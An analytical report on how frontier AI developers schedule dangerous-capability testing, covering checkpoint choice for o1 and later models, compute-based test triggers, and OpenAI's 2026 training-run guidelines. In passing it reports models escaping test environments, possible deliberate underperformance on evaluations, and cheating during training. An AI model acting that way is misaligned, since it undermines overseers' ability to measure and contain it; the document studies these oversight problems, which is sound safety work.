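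The margin also matters less if a developer installs strong safeguards in advance, as Anthropic did for Opus 5. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers apply protections designed to be sufficient for any of the possible capability results, and run detailed assessments during a limited release. If the invented developer had given D the safeguards for a High model anyway, its mistake about C would have added little risk.

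### Testing a model that keeps changing

One practical argument for testing a near-final checkpoint is that the best tests take weeks. o1's red teamers worked from October to early December. METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's next major reasoning models, took 15 days. If a similar evaluation of the released o1 had begun on 5 December, it would have ended around 20 December, after OpenAI had launched the improved version.

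On the invented calendar, a 15-day test of D also wouldn't fit between the end of training and the first customers' access. The same test of C, begun on 18 May, ends on 2 June, leaving the developer ten days of training to fix whatever the testers found.

A strict rule that developers must test the exact version they release makes it harder to fix the faults that testing finds. Suppose red teamers discover that the release candidate explains how to make a poison if the request is in verse. The developer trains the model to refuse, which produces a new, untested set of parameters. If the rule requires another round of red teaming, that round will probably find something else. The developer then has an incentive to leave small faults alone, or to block them with a filter instead of correcting the model. Testing a near-final checkpoint lets the developer act on the testers' findings.

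This argument is strongest for fixes to behaviour, such as teaching the model to refuse a new type of request, and weaker for changes that make the model more capable. Better instruction-following, which OpenAI gave as a reason for o1's late training, makes a model more useful for almost any task, including harmful ones. A sensible rule could let developers reuse test results after safety fixes and be stricter about other changes, though the two are not always easy to separate when one training run includes both.

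Cost is another argument for testing a near-final checkpoint. The Forum suggests that developers run full attack simulations only periodically and then apply the findings to "representative models". It also says that models that improve only incrementally on a tested system often need less intensive assessment. If developers can reasonably apply results from one model to another, applying them from one checkpoint to the next seems a smaller step.

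But it matters which model is more capable. In one of the Forum's examples, a new model scores consistently lower in biology than a model already judged safe to release, and the developer infers that the new one is safe too. The inference works because the model already judged safe is the more capable of the two. With a near-final checkpoint, the developer usually reasons from a less capable version to a more capable one, so the margin has to cover the difference in capability.

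### The Financial Times report

If near-final testing is justified by the time it gives testers, it matters whether they get that time. On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently received only days for their assessments.

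The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports a testing period of six months for GPT-4 and days for o3. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company is still developing. The article also claims that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to see how far an attacker could push them. That complaint is about how testers elicit a model's capabilities, and it would apply to any version.

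OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

The figures are uncertain and hard to compare. GPT-4 was a new kind of product in 2023, so later models in the same line probably needed less than its six months of testing. The reported "days" may apply to only some testers. METR had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, longer than the shortest periods in the report, but it spent them on earlier checkpoints. Most of the sources were anonymous, and each knew only part of the process.

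Still, the report weakens OpenAI's position on near-final testing. A developer that tests a near-final checkpoint accepts some uncertainty about the released model in exchange for a longer and better test. If testers get only a few days anyway, the developer loses that benefit and could have given them the final version for the same few days. Long tests find things that short ones miss. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats the report's account that GPT-4's testers discovered some dangerous capabilities two months into their work.

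OpenAI's two replies are also in tension. If automated tests are fast, OpenAI has little reason to run them on anything except the final version. That leaves a case for near-final testing only where people have to do the work, as in red teaming or trials with human participants.

### Later OpenAI cards

OpenAI had already begun to change its practice. In the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* of 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) again named a near-final checkpoint and a launched one, this time in the card as first published, and again described the later changes as small improvements on the same base model. But it used the near-final checkpoint much less than before, only for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants. It ran the automated tests for dangerous capabilities on the final model.

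OpenAI published the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* in April, five days after the *Financial Times* report. The card describes "scalable evaluations", automated tests that OpenAI ran throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, followed by a final automated sweep of the launch candidates (OpenAI, 2025). In the o1 card, OpenAI had mentioned a final sweep but not what it covered.

| Model | On a near-final or earlier checkpoint | On the released version or launch candidate |
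|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | External red teaming; Preparedness evaluations | Refusal, jailbreak, bias and multilingual tests |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | External red teaming; two persuasion tests with people | All other tests |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Automated tests during training; METR's tests; red teaming with images | Final automated sweep |

The o3-mini arrangement is easier to defend than the one for o1. Red teamers need weeks, so they start on the near-final checkpoint, while tests that take days are run on the final model. A developer can also run the same automated tests on both versions. If the scores match, the red teamers' findings probably apply to the final model too, and if they don't, the developer knows to recheck those findings.

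This comparison can miss a narrow gain that no benchmark measures, and the Forum cautions that developers can't yet reliably predict how a benchmark improvement translates into real-world ability. OpenAI's remaining reliance on o3-mini's near-final checkpoint also mattered, because two of the tests behind the model's Medium rating for persuasion had used it, and Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release.

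Outside testers also got access to more versions. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors of o3 received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, though they may not have had equal time with both. Some of the image red teaming for o3 and o4-mini covered several checkpoints of each model, and OpenAI combined the results, so a reader can't tell whether the last checkpoint was safer or more dangerous than the first.

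## The view that the released model itself must be tested

Critics of the o1 system card asked OpenAI to run its capability tests on the final model. They argued that attackers will use the released version, so a weaker version passing its tests doesn't show that the released one is safe. A few weeks later, in January 2025, OpenAI ran most of its capability tests for o3-mini on the final model.

### Mowshowitz on the o1 card

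About a week after OpenAI released o1, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that many of the card's results were for a different version of the model. He had already drafted a review of the card when he learned this. Until then he couldn't explain why o1 often did worse than o1-preview, the model it replaced. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, suspected that OpenAI had compressed o1 too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon told Patel that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. On 11 December Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released o1, and two days later he still had no substantive answer.

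Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had labelled the results "o1" and published them alongside o1, although they came from a substantially weaker model. He also thought the results could not serve as a safety test, because OpenAI had called them a lower bound on the risk and anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound. He found the scores so low that he doubted OpenAI had brought out the full ability of even the older checkpoint. He saw no sign that OpenAI had separately tested o1 pro, a version that spends more computation on each answer.

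He thought o1 might belong at Medium in more fields than OpenAI had found, but a High rating would have surprised him. OpenAI's rules allowed release at Medium, so correcting the error he suspected would not have changed the decision to release o1. He worried more that OpenAI might make the same mistakes with a later model and rate it Medium when it was really High.

### Roon's reply

Mowshowitz quotes Roon's defence that the tested checkpoint "does not follow instructions as well" as the released o1, and that the released model was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the paper. Roon answered that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the Preparedness evaluations were meant more to certify that models are not dangerous than to show off what they can do. These were informal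 posts by a pseudonymous employee, but OpenAI gave the same account of the late improvements when it added to the card on 19 December.

The point about certification has some merit. Customers comparing products want accurate scores, whereas a safety test only has to show which side of a threshold the model is on. If a checkpoint scores 20% and the threshold is 60%, it hardly matters whether the released version would score 22% or 26%.

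But a score that is too low does more harm in a safety test than in an advertisement, because it can let through a model that should have failed instead of just making a product look worse than it is. So unless the score is far from the threshold, Roon's distinction is a reason to avoid testing the weaker version.

Roon's praise for the released o1 also weakens part of OpenAI's case. The Low cybersecurity rating was easiest to defend if the released o1 only matched o1-preview, but if Roon was right, it did better. OpenAI published no hacking score for the released model, so readers could not tell how much better it was.

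### Which complaints hold up

Mowshowitz was wrong that the refusal and jailbreak tests had also used the older checkpoint. OpenAI states in the section it added later that it ran them on the released version. He could not have known this when he wrote.

The correction doesn't entirely favour OpenAI. Mowshowitz saw "substantial backsliding" on StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, and hoped that the released o1 had reversed it. If OpenAI's later account is accurate, he was already looking at the released o1's results. On this test, where higher is safer, OpenAI reports scores of 0.72 for o1, 0.66 for o1-preview and 0.83 for the smaller o1-mini. On the harder of two refusal tests, o1 scored 0.92 and o1-preview 0.934. Mowshowitz blamed the old checkpoint for the lack of improvement, but the model customers were getting had that same score.

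He also assumed that METR had tested the final o1, because the results were so strong, but METR had tested an earlier checkpoint. Correcting this mistake strengthens his argument, since OpenAI went on to improve the version whose performance he called "rather scary".

His complaint that readers had no warning is partly right. In the original card, OpenAI called the tested model "near-final" but did not say it expected the released model to be more capable.

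The complaint about the Preparedness evaluations is valid, because OpenAI confirmed that it ran them on the near-final checkpoint. The comparison with o1-preview was also uneven, since the card's o1-preview results come from the final, deployed checkpoint, as OpenAI explains in a note among the persuasion tests. Comparing a finished older model with an unfinished newer one may account for some of the decline that puzzled Patel and Mowshowitz. The note adds that OpenAI had previously evaluated a near-final checkpoint of o1-preview. OpenAI had therefore gone back and tested the deployed version, and it could have done the same for o1.

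### Why instruction-following affects a capability test

Better instruction-following can determine whether a model completes a long task. In OpenAI's hacking tests, o1 had up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. In each round it had to write a command that the tools could read, interpret the output and choose the next step.

Suppose a task takes 20 commands, the model always knows which command to use, and a single badly formed command ruins the attempt. If the model formats 95% of its commands correctly, it succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. At 99%, it succeeds in about 82%. A model could therefore cross a 60% threshold by formatting its commands better, without learning anything new about hacking.

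Real models can recover from some errors, which makes the effect smaller, and so do repeated attempts. If formatting errors occurred at random, a model with the 12 attempts that o1 had would solve nearly every task in this example at least once, even at the lower success rate. The near-final o1 still did much worse than o1-preview on college-level challenges, so it probably either made the same mistakes repeatedly or was worse at hacking in some other way.

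A quiz question needs only one answer, so the same improvement should barely change the score. The results in the o1 card roughly fit this:

| Test | What the model had to do | Near-final o1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| College-level hacking | Use tools for up to 60 rounds | 13% | 25% |
| Machine-learning competitions, ten attempts | Build and train a model, then debug it | 24% | 37% |
| Software repairs | Write a patch within a fixed procedure | 40.9% | 41.3% |
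| Laboratory protocols | Write short answers | 33–34% | 36% |

The near-final o1 fell well behind only on the two tests that involved long work with tools. But this is weak evidence from a few tests, and formatting errors alone would not explain why the two models did about equally well in the machine-learning competitions when they had fewer attempts.

If the pattern is real, the choice of checkpoint could have affected OpenAI's cybersecurity and autonomy ratings more than its biology rating, which relied more on written answers and expert judgment. Mowshowitz was suspicious of the same two ratings and cited METR's estimate that about 70% of o1's failures were spurious. For example, suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. At METR's rate, 42 of its 60 failures are spurious. If the developer fixes the causes of half of those 42, the model solves 61 tasks.

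Testing the released version is one way to catch such a gain, and better elicitation is another. According to OpenAI, METR did not know which tool-use formats OpenAI had trained o1 on. With that information, METR might have avoided many of the failures with the checkpoint it already had. However, testers can only work around faults they have noticed, and late training may also fix faults they missed.

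### Former OpenAI employees

The most direct objection from a former employee is the anonymous complaint in the *Financial Times* report about tests on unfinished checkpoints.

Steven Adler, who previously led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI according to his Lawfare author profile, made a milder remark under his own name in a forum comment. He wrote that companies sometimes run fuller sets of tests on checkpoints that are "far along but not yet the version that'll be shipped", and added, "I agree this isn't sufficient of course." He was discussing tests during training at AI companies in general. He did not mention o1 or say there that every release needs a full retest.

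In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler argues at more length for testing task-specific versions, which companies would train to show how far a model can be pushed on one dangerous ability, such as designing a new bioweapon. He found that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. A commenter called Daniel, who said he was on a team that helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them.

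Adler and Mowshowitz both want to avoid underestimating a model, but Mowshowitz wants results for the model that customers use, while Adler wants to test a task-specific version that may never reach them. On the invented calendar, a variant of checkpoint C trained on bioweapons tasks might score higher than the ordinary checkpoint D, and so give a better idea of the worst case. A variant trained from D would satisfy both critics, but the developer would have to make it after 12 June, when it has the least time.

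### Remedies and their costs

Critics of near-final testing can accept less than a full repeat of the tests. The table shows how six possible remedies would apply to the hypothetical developer, who finished training on 12 June and planned to give the first customers access on 23 June.

| Remedy | Cost to the developer | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat all the tests on D | A delay of at least three days if they take two weeks, plus fees for testers | Any fix made afterwards creates another untested version |
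| Run a short confirmatory test on D | A few days before release | The test may miss a narrow gain |
| State a safety margin for C's results | Extra tests or safeguards for some harmless models | The gain may exceed the margin |
| Name the tested version in every table | A little editing | The versions still differ |
| Write down when C's results carry over to D | A light test and a written justification | The developer judges whether the conditions hold |
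| Release C | The improvements from 25 days of training | Customers get a worse product |

Naming the version takes so little effort that a developer has little excuse for not doing it. If OpenAI had labelled its columns "near-final o1" and "released o1", Mowshowitz would not have misattributed the jailbreak results, and Patel would have had less reason to think that OpenAI had made the model worse. But neither of them could have learned from the labels whether the released o1 was below the thresholds.

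A full retest would come closest to answering that, but part of its cost is paying skilled people. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI scheduled human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, a company representative told *The Washington Post* (republished by the Sun Journal). The team did dry runs a few weeks before the launch so that it could begin as soon as it had the model. Such preparation saves time, but it can't shorten a two-week study to two days.

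A company that waits for the results may also lose customers to one that doesn't. In April 2025 a current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called OpenAI's shortened schedule "reckless". Days later Adler (2025), in *Clear-Eyed AI*, proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI so that a company would not fall behind because of safety. To satisfy critics of near-final testing, this period would have to begin when the final version is ready, because otherwise a company could spend it testing earlier checkpoints.

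OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the final tests turned up anything alarming. The invented developer could do the same with C. Such a fallback makes it easier to act on a bad result, because the company can still launch a model on the planned date.

Short confirmatory tests are a good compromise, but they need enough questions. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error is about five points for each version and seven for the difference between them, so the eleven-point rise from C to D could be chance. With 400 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 3.5 points, and the rise would be hard to attribute to chance. One of OpenAI's tests on laboratory protocols for o1 had 108 questions, and its virology test had 350. Testers can get more precision from a small set by giving both versions the same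 questions several times.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a developer might comply with the EU code, includes written conditions for lighter testing. Under "similarly safe or safer models", the hypothetical developer may assess a new model more lightly if it resembles a reference model whose risks are already known to be acceptable. The developer must find no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and any minor gain in capability must not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no other change that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. If the new model meets these conditions, the developer still runs lighter tests and documents its reasons.

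METR's draft also includes safety margins to allow for improvements after a test and for the possibility that testers failed to bring out a model's full ability. The size of these margins might be based on past experience. A developer with good records of earlier models could set a margin fairly precisely, while one without them would have to guess or make it wide.

METR wrote the conditions for comparing a new model with an earlier one, so they don't quite fit two checkpoints of one product. METR's revised *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (November 2025) addresses such checkpoints more directly. It quotes EU guidelines under which everything a company develops from one large pre-training run counts as the same model. The framework's imaginary developer runs light tests after each post-training phase and repeats the full assessment if capabilities change materially. METR cautions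 that the text does not represent its recommendations, and that it does not believe the measures would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

Under either version, the invented developer would have to run a light test on D before relying on C's results. If that test were precise enough to detect the rise from 52% to 63%, C's results would not carry over to D. OpenAI would have needed similar scores from both o1 checkpoints, including on tasks that use tools, where better instruction-following was most likely to matter.

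## The view that testing must recur during training

A developer can't test the released model until that model exists. Suppose the invented developer's model becomes good enough at hacking in early April, partway through post-training, to need stronger safeguards. The company's programmers start using checkpoint B on 13 April, but a test of checkpoint D can't begin before 12 June. Even if that test is flawless, staff will already have spent two months using a model that needed tighter control. A thief who copied B in April would also have had the same hacking ability before the release.

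Advocates of recurring tests want the developer to find out soon after a model crosses a threshold. Their argument is strongest for harms that can occur without customers using the model, such as theft of its parameters or the model acting on its own.

Some safety rules also can't work without tests during training. In its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would continue developing a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "high" or below. It also promised to tighten security against theft by the time a model's risk before safeguards reached "high". A company that first measures these risks after training may find that it should have stopped or tightened security weeks earlier.

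This view was once close to standard. An early edition of METR's comparison, which covered three companies' policies, describes evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment as typical.

### Effective compute

A developer that wants to test during training needs a rule for when to do it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training method. In its simplest form,

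*E* = *C* × *A*

where *C* is the computation and *A* is how much more the method gets out of each unit than some reference method does. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

*C* is easy to count, but the developer has to infer *A* from how well the model performs. During pre-training, it can use the error that the model makes in predicting text, which tends to fall smoothly as computation grows. If the error *L* is proportional to *C*^(−*b*), then a new model has

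(*L*_old / *L*_new)^(1/*b*)

times the effective compute of the old one. The exponent *b* is small, so the result is very sensitive to measurement. With *b* = 0.05, a fall in error from 2.00 to 1.87 means 3.8 times the effective compute, and a fall to 1.85 means 4.8 times. A difference of about 1% in the measured error would decide whether a rule based on fourfold growth required a test.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because a small amount of added computation can change what a model can do. For example, o1 got its ability to reason at length from reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model. If pre-training took 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning added five, the total would rise by 5%, far too little to matter under any of the companies' rules. Measuring the error in predicting text doesn't solve this either, because a model can become much better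 at solving problems without becoming better at predicting ordinary web pages.

A developer could instead ask how much more pre-training would have produced the same improvement. If the model now programs as well as one pre-trained with ten times the computation, its effective compute for programming has grown tenfold, but its effective compute for virology may have barely changed. The developer would therefore need a separate figure for each ability, and could only work it out by testing that ability, even though the measure is meant to determine when to test.

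Developers can use quick tests during training to decide when to run more demanding ones. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers monitor "leading indicators", such as benchmark scores and prediction error, and look for departures from the pattern of earlier models. Some have begun building dashboards that show these indicators in real time. A sudden rise in scores can lead to fuller tests, and then to tighter security for the rest of the run. A surprisingly low score also deserves attention, since the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

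### Anthropic's move from three months to six

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including increases that occurred mid-training, and also every three months. The three-month tests were meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools, which a measure of compute could easily miss.

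In October 2024 Anthropic kept the factor of four but lengthened the interval to six months. It said it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation, and admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late under the old policy. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, the May 2025 version of the policy called for full testing after either a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning.

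The stated reason has merit, because good elicitation takes time and a hurried test can give false reassurance. But the change is large compared with the time needed to build a model. If the invented developer had last assessed a model on 5 January, a three-month rule would require a test by 5 April, eight days before its programmers got checkpoint B. A six-month rule would require one by 5 July, five days after the public release, so the developer would need some other rule to make it test the model before release.

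Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, put the recurring duty mainly into periodic Risk Reports, which version 3.4 keeps. Each report covers the company's models together, so its timing depends less on how fast one model is growing in training. Anthropic still says it generally tests several snapshots during a run, but an outsider would find it harder to show that the company had missed such a test than that it was three days late.

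### OpenAI's twofold rule

In December 2023, OpenAI promised more than Anthropic had. It would test before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. A later passage in its framework shows that OpenAI meant this to cover checkpoints within a training run. Its testers would also use versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, without safeguards, and report monthly to the company's leadership and board.

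One of OpenAI's example scenarios shows how tests and forecasts were supposed to work together. Testers discover a better prompting technique and forecast that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. OpenAI then stops developing that model until safeguards are ready, and keeps testing every month. The scenario was fictional, but in August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

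Version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, has no twofold rule. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the removal. The closest it comes to giving a reason is saying that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This explains why the amount of computation had become a poor trigger for testing, but not why OpenAI also dropped the promise to test during training, since more frequent improvement is a reason to test more often. OpenAI still ran automated tests throughout the training of o3 and o4-mini, which it released the same week, but it no longer had a numerical rule that required them.

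OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework left the gap open. Its risk process applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, so it doesn't cover a model that exists only inside a training run.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, had the widest gaps between tests. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. To compensate for the gaps, it planned evaluations that would give a warning some way before a model reached a dangerous level of capability.

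The fixed numbers were gone by version 3.0, of September 2025. The Future of Life Institute describes "regular" early-warning evaluations, with alert thresholds set in advance and a frequency that Google can adjust as progress accelerates. Google doesn't seem to have publicly explained why it dropped the numbers, but the new wording suggests it was because a fixed interval can be too long when models improve quickly.

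There is some evidence that the flexible version works. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach Google's first critical level for helping with cyberattacks, but its results set off the alert below that level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards, which a sixfold rule would not have required. But a company with discretion over the frequency can also choose to test less often. In the same comparison, Meta's framework puts more weight on the end of a run, and the company repeats its evaluations when a model has finished or nearly finished training.

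### What critics made of the intervals

The forum post *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed OpenAI's rule of testing at every twofold increase in computation as possibly wiser than Anthropic's rule of testing at every fourfold increase. According to the post, in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase. If one important ability can emerge that quickly, another might emerge over a threefold increase or less, between two of Anthropic's tests.

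The worry is better founded than the example used to support it. Under Anthropic's fourfold rule, at least one test falls within any fivefold growth, so Anthropic would have had a chance to see in-context learning as it emerged. Under Google's sixfold rule, the whole change could have happened between tests. An ability that emerged over threefold growth could fall between two of Anthropic's tests, but not between two of OpenAI's. Nobody knows how abruptly the next dangerous ability will appear, which is a fair reason to prefer the shorter interval.

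The post's praise came with the condition that OpenAI be able to stick to its rule. The rule lasted sixteen months on paper.

Frequent tests don't help much if the threshold is set at the wrong level. Another forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, summarised the rule as a test at least every twofold increase, but expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds in the finished version. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz liked having separate thresholds for deployment and for further training. He also argued that thresholds need to allow for what internet users will bring out after a release that testers can't.

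### A run that ends at 64 times the last assessed model

Suppose the invented developer's pre-training run, from 5 January to 13 March, ends at 64 times the effective compute of the last model the developer assessed. A rule that requires a test at every twofold increase in effective compute would require six tests. A fourfold rule would require three, and a sixfold rule two. For this run, a *k*-fold rule requires log 64 / log *k* tests, rounded down.

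The tests can be dated by assuming that the developer uses computation at a steady rate for all 67 days and doesn't change its methods. This overstates how capable the early checkpoints are, since a large model that has barely started training is usually worse than a small one that has finished training with the same amount of computation.

| Rule | Tests, as multiples of the last assessed model | Day of the run | First test after a threshold crossed at 17× | First test after one crossed at 40× |
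|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 2, 4, 8, 17, 34, 67 | 32× (day 34) | 64× (day 67) |
| Fourfold | 4, 16, 64 | 4, 17, 67 | 64× (day 67) | 64× (day 67) |
| Sixfold | 6, 36 | 6, 38 | 36× (day 38) | None during the run |

A stricter rule reduces the worst case, since a model can grow by at most a factor of *k* before the next test, but it doesn't always give the earlier warning. If the model crosses the threshold at 17 times, on day 18, the sixfold rule happens to give a warning after 20 days, while under the fourfold rule the developer finds out after 49 days, at the end of the run.

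The tests also bunch at the beginning of the run. Under the twofold rule, the developer tests four times in the first 17 days and then not at all between day 34 and day 67, although the second half of the run uses as much computation as the first. A three-month calendar rule that started with the run wouldn't help, because the run lasts only 67 days. A developer that wanted even coverage would need to add tests at fixed points late in the run, or use the indicators that take little effort to measure to decide when to add them.

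Once post-training begins, total training compute barely grows. If reinforcement learning raises it from 64 to 67, none of the rules in the table requires another test, although the model learns to use tools and finish long tasks during these months. OpenAI would still have had a duty to test, because its 2023 rule was one example of a wider promise to catch any non-trivial change. A developer that adopted the compute threshold without that promise would have no such duty.

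### Testing a half-trained model

Critics of recurring tests can fairly argue that the results may be uninformative. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it may fail a hacking task that it has the knowledge to complete. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessing models during training poses technical challenges that need more research.

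OpenAI's answer in 2023 was to fine-tune the model for each kind of misuse before testing it. This helps, but in the run above, a developer following the twofold rule would have to do it six times for each kind. A quick round of fine-tuning is also unlikely to draw out as much capability as three months of post-training will. Results from an early checkpoint are therefore better evidence of danger than of safety. If a fine-tuned copy from day 34 can carry out an attack, later versions probably can too, but if it fails, the finished model may still succeed.

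Testers can learn more from an early checkpoint by scoring parts of a task. The Forum describes developers exploring partial credit and tasks of graduated difficulty for this purpose. If an attack has ten steps and all must succeed, a checkpoint that completes each step half the time completes 0.1% of attacks. At 70% per step, a later checkpoint completes 3%, and at 90%, a third completes 35%. A tester who counts only finished attacks would see almost no progress until the third checkpoint, even though the step scores rose steadily.

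Partial scores probably can't be used to establish whether an early checkpoint is below a threshold, and the trend in scores may not continue once reinforcement learning begins. But the hypothetical developer could use them to decide whether to look again before it gives checkpoint B to its programmers.

### The cost of interrupting a run

A developer can copy a checkpoint and test the copy while training continues. Pausing for a two-week assessment at each of the six tests would add 84 days, which is longer than the run itself. When training continues during a test, the results are slightly out of date. A two-week test of the checkpoint from day 34 ends on day 48, when the model has grown from 32 to about 45 times the last assessed model, but that is still 19 days before the run ends. Automated tests take only days, so a developer could run those at every step and save the long assessments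 for when the scores jump.

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. These costs came from rebuilding and monitoring the training systems, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a capability test, but they do show what a company may have to spend if a test goes badly.

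### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI again addressed safety during training on 28 September 2026, after a summer in which its models had escaped their test environments. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe.

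Safety cases come from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended them to development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

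Under the guidelines, developers should train the model in ways that don't reward cheating, contain it in secure environments, and monitor it live. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants developers to attack their own containment using checkpoints from frontier training runs, after a safety analysis. In the invented case, that would mean asking checkpoint A to break out of the environment in which the developer plans to train B. This is a kind of capability test, and it is useful because it measures the model against the actual barrier. Developers have to repeat it as the model improves.

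The fullest account of the procedure is in Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan for pausing all affected runs.

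Under OpenAI's 2023 rule, growth in the model triggered a review, which focused mainly on what the model could do. In its new approach, the trigger is the decision to start or continue a training run, and most of the guidelines concern whether the developer can carry on without the model misbehaving or escaping. This avoids the difficulty of measuring effective compute, but a developer would still need capability tests.

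The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express notes that they don't cover internal or external deployment, for which OpenAI described separate safety reviews in November.

### Who judges the safety case

The people who can veto a run are a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the power isn't held at a single level of management. He calls the guidelines "a good aspirational list" but doubts that following all of them would be enough of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

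Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes that its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to limit the incidents. He thinks OpenAI should first have to guarantee that its training won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz is more willing to accept some damage, as long as it is bounded and OpenAI pays for it.

There is evidence that commercial pressure has affected such decisions. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* cites messages seen by *The New York Times* in which two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. A spokesperson told the paper that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously but recognises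 "a need to move faster" on security. The exchange came before the new guidelines. A written dissent would have made the warning harder to ignore, but the same executives could still have overruled it unless one of them was willing to use a veto.

Outside assessors may help. Mowshowitz reports that, under the agreements of November 2026, six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. One of the claims they will examine is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The published terms let Apollo report a bad finding, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop a training run.

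## Whether internal use should require an assessment

OpenAI's guidelines for training runs cover whether training may continue, but not who may use the resulting model. In the invented calendar, the developer's programmers start using checkpoint B on 13 April, two months before post-training ends. Customers don't get access to the model until 23 June. People who study these policies disagree about whether internal use or release to customers should trigger a required assessment.

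Both sides agree that staff use carries some risk. Those who would wait until release to assess a model think ordinary security and supervision can handle the risk for a few months. Their opponents reply that a company can't know how much security and supervision a model needs until it has found out what the model can do.

### The case for waiting until release

A company knows who its employees are and can check their backgrounds, log what they type and dismiss them. It can do little of this with customers. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a capable model to plan a serious attack. Ten million customers would include about 100 such people, while a staff of 500 would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one.

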